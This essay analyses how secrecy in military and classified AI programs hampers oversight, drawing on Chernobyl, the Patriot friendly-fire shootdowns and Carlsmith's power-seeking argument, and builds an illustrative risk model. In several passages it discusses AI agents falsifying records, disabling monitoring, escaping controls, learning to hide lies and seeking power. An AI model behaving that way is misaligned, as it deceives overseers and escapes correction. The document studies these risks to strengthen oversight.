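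The limit mattered much more than that because the emergency shutdown depended on it. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before it slowed down. An emergency shutdown would still slow the reaction strongly with about 30 rods' worth of absorption in the core, but with seven it would speed the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

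On April 26, 1986, Chernobyl's operators were running a test with far too few control rods in the core. When they pressed the shutdown button, the falling rods probably added to the power surge that destroyed the reactor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Shteynberg's commission thought the operators might have acted differently if they had understood the danger.

Secrecy explains only part of the disaster. Engineers discovered the graphite problem in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it. He said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed the limit. Many experts apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

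Pressure to produce electricity also led operators at both plants to break safety rules, so a fuller warning might not have been enough. Nor was there a strong regulator to insist on repairs. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry, which was also responsible for the reactor's design.

Outsiders helped find the cause of the Chernobyl disaster. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the control rods' design flaw. Analysts elsewhere tried to reproduce the power surge from the published data. Some found that the known causes could not easily explain it and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect the following year. The analysts could do this work only because the Soviet Union had released detailed measurements, which a military might not do after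 an AI failure.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US military was more open about its Patriot air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, studied the Patriot's performance and found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked very poorly. The task force wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because the same weakness had shown up in many training exercises. It was puzzled that a lasting fix had never gained enough support.

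The Patriot's software was also a poor match for the war. Its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had already said in a July 2003 briefing that the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded.

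The military noticed the identification problem and investigated the deaths despite classification. The task force heard from the Army's inspector general, the Air Force, the National Security Agency and the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, among others. Few civilian investigators could have gathered all of them. Restrictions on information may still have hindered the military's own analysis, since one briefing concerned a ban on moving data in and out of the war zone.

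People without security clearances saw much less. The task force finished its work in June 2004, but its full report is classified. The board posted a short summary in early March 2005, according to SpaceNews, almost two years after the shootdowns. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. The summary gave the main lessons, including the need for more human control, but outside engineers could not examine the evidence.

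The U.S. Army Research Laboratory also released a report on the human side of the incidents, which called the friendly-fire rate "unacceptable" at 18% of engagements. That matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements, counting the nine missiles:

2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

The rate was only about one in 20,000 when measured against 41,000 flights. Both figures are useful, but calculating them requires knowing how often the system fired and how many aircraft flew. Similarly, investigators can learn little from a list of ten AI failures unless they also know whether the agent did a hundred tasks or a million. Classification may hide the number of tasks as well as the failures.

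By December 2004, the U.S. Army said it had improved the Patriot with changes to hardware, software and tactics. The public had limited ways to check this. In 2005 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, publicly reported that one interceptor had missed its target in a test, but put the details of other tests in a classified report. The office also said that a realistic test of a Patriot battalion needed simulators that included friendly aircraft.

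The Patriot case supports partial publication, because a government can release the main technical lessons of a failure without revealing everything about a weapon. But releasing those lessons did not explain why the military had failed to fix a problem it already knew about, and someone outside the program still had to press for the repair.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes national security agencies harder to hold to account. Her 2025 book describes a "double black box". She explains in a podcast that the outer box is the secrecy that has long surrounded these agencies, and the inner box is the AI, whose workings people cannot easily understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), in *The Double Black Box*).

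People can still look for faults in an AI system that is only secret or only opaque. If a secret program uses ordinary software, a cleared inspector can read the code. If a company releases an opaque model to the public, thousands of people can probe it for faults. When a secret program uses an opaque model, a few cleared people have to find the faults without readable rules or help from the public. The Patriot missile system's engineers could examine rules that people had written, but a language model has no such list of rules for choosing its answers, and an explanation that it gives an inspector may be wrong or even deceptive.

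Deeks's argument weakens the usual defense of secrecy in a democracy, which is that cleared officials watch the agencies on the public's behalf. Those officials may have full access and still not understand what they see. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, describes the critical question of Deeks's book as how to hold the executive branch accountable for its use of AI. That question is partly about law, but a president might follow every rule on secrecy and still use a system that nobody in the government can properly evaluate.

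Deeks's metaphor fits an unaltered commercial model, which outside researchers can study in public, less well than one the government has secretly retrained or built. Logs and tests can also reveal a good deal about what a model does, even when nobody can explain why. Human judgment is opaque too, but investigators can question an officer under oath, and a court can punish the officer for lying.

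### Cleared people who could look inside

Several bodies have the legal power to examine secret programs. Their usefulness depends on whether they could discover something like the logistics agent's false deliveries and make anyone act on it.

An inspector general is an independent investigator inside a government agency who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and broad access to records. The secretary of defense can block an investigation of certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must be told. The president can remove an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate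 the inspectors general.

Inspectors general are used to finding waste, fraud and broken rules. They could show that a unit skipped a required test, but might struggle to show that the test itself could not detect deception. The Pentagon's testing office has more relevant technical experience, but it lost about half its staff in 2025.

The law requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The armed services committees oversee most military programs. These committees can question officials in secret and cut a program's budget. But each intelligence committee has only a few dozen staff to watch all the intelligence agencies. Lawmakers also depend heavily on what agencies tell them, so they are unlikely to learn of a failure that the program itself has missed.

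Outside experts with clearances could add technical skill. The Patriot task force included people from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, retired officers and employees of defense companies. Its frank criticism shows that the Pentagon's own advisers can be useful. But it began work only after three people had died, and the Pentagon decided what it would study. To catch a deceptive agent earlier, experts would need continuing access to the exact model, its tools and its logs, and the right to take their concerns to Congress.

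A whistleblower might be the only person who notices that something is wrong. An intelligence employee can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then normally has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The process covers serious problems in an intelligence activity, but not differences of opinion about policy. An analyst with proof that an AI agent falsified records would have a strong case, but one who only thought the agency tested its models too little might not.

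The process can also fail. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Federal law forbids retaliation against intelligence employees who use the official channels, but they generally cannot enforce this protection in court. Employees who lose their clearance usually lose their job too.

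Each of these bodies has some use, and together they can see much more than the public can. But most of them need someone inside the program to recognize a failure first, which is a serious weakness if the failure is an AI agent hiding its own behavior.

### When confidentiality helps

Secrecy can make people more honest about their mistakes. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation that looks only for ways to prevent another crash. It promises some witnesses confidentiality, so a pilot who might otherwise fear punishment has less reason to hide an error. A separate investigation prepares a report for the public.

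Like military programs, civilian safety systems keep some information confidential. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses, removed the names and made the reports available for others to study. State frontier-AI laws also keep incident reports out of public records.

The reporting systems differ in who receives the information and what the recipient can do with it. NASA does not run the airlines, and California's emergency office has no stake in whether any particular AI model succeeds. Both can compare reports from competing organizations. A military unit that reports only to its own commander gets much less of this benefit, however candid its staff are. The Soviet weapons ministry was also a closed community of experts, and it did not share the truth about the Leningrad accident with another ministry that was about to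 run the same type of reactor.

A military could design a better closed system that collects reports from every service, protects the people who send them, and notifies the supplier of any fault in the underlying model. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would make these incidents easier to record and compare, especially if people outside the programs could read it.

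Some details should stay secret, at least for a time. If a phrase in a message could make an AI logistics agent send fuel to the wrong base, publishing that phrase would help an enemy. Software researchers often report a flaw to the manufacturer first and publish it after it has been fixed. The military could do the same, and describe the fault in the model without naming the base or the mission.

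### Secrecy in the testing of commercial models

Classification now also affects how the US government assesses models that companies build for the public. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, calls for classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and for voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". President Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

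Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The order states that it does not create a licensing system, and the government's access comes with protections for companies' confidential information.

The NSA knows a lot about real cyberattacks, so its tests may find dangers that public benchmarks miss. Agencies may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could let a company fix a problem before release. But uncleared researchers cannot check whether the NSA applies its threshold equally to rival companies. The tests also measure hacking skill, which is only part of takeover risk, since a model with mediocre hacking skills could still deceive its users.

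The same order sets up a much fuller system for learning from security flaws in ordinary software. The Treasury Department leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part. Morrison Foerster describes no similar clearinghouse for failures of the AI models themselves, such as an agent that disables its monitoring.

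The benchmarks and the access system were both due by August 1, but little public evidence shows how far the agencies have carried out either. On August 5, Defense One reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures as models were "breaking free" of their controls. According to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while companies offered ideas that would let federal contracts continue. The public does not know what the measures require, so outside experts cannot judge whether they would work.

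Outsiders learned much more about the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim was another company with its own records and customers. The European Commission could ask OpenAI about recent incidents, and researchers could look for similar behavior in other models. If an agent escaped its limits on a classified network and reached only other classified systems, no outside victim could report it.

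President Trump's June memorandum also affects the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian tester of AI models. It revoked a 2024 memorandum that had given the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, a role in testing frontier models. In 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included how easily attackers could hijack agents built on them. Researchers could read the results and dispute the methods.

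Morrison Foerster does not list the Commerce Department among the agencies that the June order directs to set up new cybersecurity and AI governance structures. This omission does not mean that the center has stopped testing or publishing, but an intelligence agency now decides which models are "covered," based on tests that the public cannot see.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune.

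Clayton and Michael could help inform more of the people who need to know about AI failures. Between them they have access to intelligence and military programs that a civilian regulator cannot inspect, and the task force is also supposed to talk to AI companies and public interest groups. The task force could collect reports of failures from secret programs and pass the technical lessons to developers. But its announced duties do not include collecting such reports or publishing what it learns, and both men also represent organizations that want to use the models.

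## How much risk one uncovered program could carry

A gap in civilian law adds to takeover risk only if an AI system in an uncovered program could do harm that nobody can reverse. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI helps to trace how that might happen, because it divides the risk into six steps. Each has a rough probability, which assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. By 2070:

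1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some unsafe systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
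6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%. He chose them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first would probably be higher now.

Correction could stop $1 trillion in damage from becoming a permanent loss of power. Carlsmith compares that amount of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far short of losing control of the world. Governments might respond with recalls, new laws or a global ban on some systems. Carlsmith's 40% in step 5 means he thought people would more likely than not recover even after that much damage.

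An uncovered program does little to change how hard it is to build safe AI. It has more effect on whether someone deploys an unsafe system and whether people can then correct it. Carlsmith expects that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless. Secrecy, hacking skill, computing power and control of automated weapons would all help a system resist correction, and a military program might provide several of them at once. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that deployed systems would disempower humanity if they began seeking power in harmful ways. If uncovered programs raised that to 50%, his overall estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 would rise from about 5% to 6.4%.

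Correction also relies on early failures in weaker systems, which Carlsmith calls warning shots. People may learn the wrong lesson from these failures. A system punished for lying may learn to tell only lies that nobody catches. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will notice, so a drop in reported failures could mean that the systems have become safer or better at hiding their failures.

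### Does the least careful program decide?

Protection from an AI takeover is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped provide it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) showed that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest or largest contribution rather than the sum of them all. It equals the smallest on a low island where each family maintains one stretch of the dike, because the sea comes in at the lowest point. It equals the largest when one person's success is enough for everyone.

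Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home long before the rest of the world, but had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived anywhere. The eradication program cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

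Preventing a takeover is similar if a single escaped system could defeat everyone else's precautions. California's rules for OpenAI, however strict, would then protect no one from a careless military program. Helping the least careful program, for example by giving it better tests, would be more useful. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book in *Book Review*, notes that weakest-link problems give every country a reason to support the stability of all the others. But weakest-link reasoning applies only to programs whose AI could become capable of a takeover, not to those whose AI only recognizes tanks.

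AI safety research depends more on the single best effort. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, classifies the technical problems of safe superintelligence this way. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which American researchers developed and the whole world used. A classified program could use any safety method that a company published, though a military might keep its own discoveries secret.

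Containing an escaped system depends largely on many efforts adding up. Each hospital that fixes its software and each data center that checks its customers leaves the system fewer places to operate. Carlsmith also points out that many separate systems could cause a catastrophe together even if none could alone. In that case, one small uncovered program would add only a little risk, but a hundred would add much more.

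Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will neglect weakest-link problems less than other public goods, because nobody can leave the work to someone else, as everyone can with best-shot problems. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this with experiments in which the players contributed in turn. A secret program lacks some of the conditions for this result, because outsiders can't see how careful it is and its leaders may not know that it is the weakest link.

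Barrett is less hopeful about bioterrorism, another weakest-link problem. No country can rely on the others to stop an attack, so each is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Governments that suspect a secret AI program abroad might likewise spend more on containment, which would help only if containment is possible.

### A simple model

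The risk from one program is roughly the product of three chances:

risk = C × U × N

C is the chance that the program's AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, say within ten years. U is the chance that such an AI has a dangerous fault that the program fails to correct in time. N is the chance that nobody outside the program can then contain the result.

The table applies the risk model to two imaginary programs, one that uses a commercial AI model and one that secretly trains its own frontier model. All the numbers, including the ranges in brackets, are invented to show how the risk model works and are not estimates.

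| | Program using a commercial model | Secret frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| C: AI becomes dangerous | 40% (20% to 80%) | 5% (0.5% to 50%) |
| U: program fails to correct it | 10% (3% to 30%) | 40% (20% to 80%) |
| N: others fail to contain it | 2% (0.2% to 20%) | 25% (10% to 60%) |
| Risk | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

The commercial model gets a high C because AI companies are already at the frontier. Its U and N are low because millions of civilians might notice its faults and defenders can study the same model. The secret program gets a low C because no public evidence shows that any government has trained a frontier model. If one did, few people could test the model and outsiders would have no experience with it.

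Doubling any of the three chances doubles the risk, so the chance with the widest range in proportion to its size matters most. For the program using a commercial model, that is containment (N). Moving N from the bottom of its range to the top raises the risk from 0.008% to 0.8%, so finding out what the military has connected the model to would improve the estimate most. For the secret program, C matters most. It moves the risk from 0.05% to 5%, so finding out whether the program exists and how advanced it is would help most.

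The total also doesn't show how much the programs differ. Once its AI is dangerous, the secret program has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that nobody contains, 50 times the other program's 0.2%. The secret program's overall risk is only about six times as high.

The three chances are not independent. A more capable AI is better at hiding its faults from the program and harder for outsiders to contain. Secrecy can also make faults harder to find, because it limits who can test the AI, and make the AI harder to contain, because it delays any warning to the outside world.

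Suppose that the secret program's AI is equally likely to be cunning or clumsy. If it is cunning, U is 70% and N is 45%. If it is clumsy, they are 10% and 5%. The averages are still 40% and 25%, as in the table, but the chance of both failures together is now:

½ × (0.70 × 0.45) + ½ × (0.10 × 0.05) = 16%

That is higher than the 10% from multiplying the averages, and it raises the program's overall risk from 0.5% to 0.8%. Carlsmith warns that people tend to treat the steps of an argument as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the six steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

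### What could raise or lower the risk

Faults that a military's model shares with the civilian version are easier to find and correct, but they can also cause seemingly separate programs to fail together. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one among twenty programs like the first in the table would be about 1.6%. If all twenty ran the same model, that chance would be lower, but several might fail at once and be much harder to contain.

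A military model that lags behind the commercial frontier is usually easier to contain. If it is a year old, researchers have had a year to study it and defenders can use newer models. A secret model ahead of the frontier would be harder to contain. Hegseth's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days would remove most of the Pentagon's lag and some of the protection it provides.

Access to weapons and infrastructure makes containment harder, but a classified network can make it easier because such networks are normally separate from the internet. An agent confined to one might control dangerous equipment but have nowhere to copy itself.

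Even a careful program may be unable to correct a model that has been stolen, because switching off its own copy would not affect the stolen one. Spies can also steal a commercial model from the company that made it, so a military copy adds risk mainly by giving them another place to steal it from. A secret model might be better protected, but it would also be a more valuable target.

A program can also raise the risk by frightening rivals, even if its AI never becomes dangerous. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries that could build superintelligence. A country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing then makes sense only if the rival is rushing too. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers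 this more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, in which each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does.

Suspicion of a secret program could undermine that hope. If a country puts the chance that its rival is secretly rushing at p, holding back carries an extinction risk of 60% × p + 10% × (1 − p). This exceeds the 50% risk of rushing once p is above 80%. A country that cared only about survival would need to be fairly sure its rival was rushing before it rushed too, but one that also wanted to win would need less evidence.

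*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who would all be hurt by a catastrophe. In the model, this shared risk cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, so it does not deter them, however large it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and gives developers a reason to move people from safety to other work.

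The estimated effect of racing depends heavily on a model's assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI companies. In its model, racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with coordination if the chance at full speed is 75%, but by only 21 points if that chance is 25%.

Better-aligned AI elsewhere could help contain a dangerous system. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues for using frontier AI to make new systems safer, judge how risky they are and restrain their development. For example, a company's model might find and fix the software flaws an escaped military agent would need to exploit. This works best when the defenders have the stronger model and know they need it. But as Carlsmith notes in the earlier report, a dangerous agent might behave well for years and seek power only after other failures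 had weakened society.

### A lagging military, or one fatal failure?

People who think uncovered programs matter little can point out that the simple model counts a program's whole risk rather than the risk it adds. If the Pentagon runs a year-old commercial AI model, civilians have already used it in many more places. Any general tendency to seek power would probably have appeared in that civilian use, and closing the military program would hardly change total risk worldwide.

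This argument is good for an unaltered model in an office. It is weaker if the military has retrained the model or connected it to weapons, because civilian experience is then less useful for predicting how the system will behave or how much harm it could do. Even an old model might be the first of its kind able to launch an attack.

The opposite argument is that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe if the system has privileged access. Carlsmith compares dangerous AI to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Carlsmith argues that a building storing such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, a standard we don't apply to bridges, because such attacks aren't unlikely enough to ignore. The safety records of high-security biological laboratories and nuclear weapons facilities are, in Carlsmith's view, far from comforting. By this reasoning, a 1 in 1,250 chance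 of a takeover would be intolerable, even though many ordinary activities carry higher risks of lesser harm.

But unlike a virus, which spreads by itself, an AI system needs computers to run on. An agent that misused missiles could kill thousands of people and still be running on machines that soldiers could unplug. To keep power, it would also need copies elsewhere, money, or people willing to help it. Privileged access to weapons is therefore not enough for a takeover, but it could be enough to start a nuclear war, which would be irreversible even if no AI system held power afterward.
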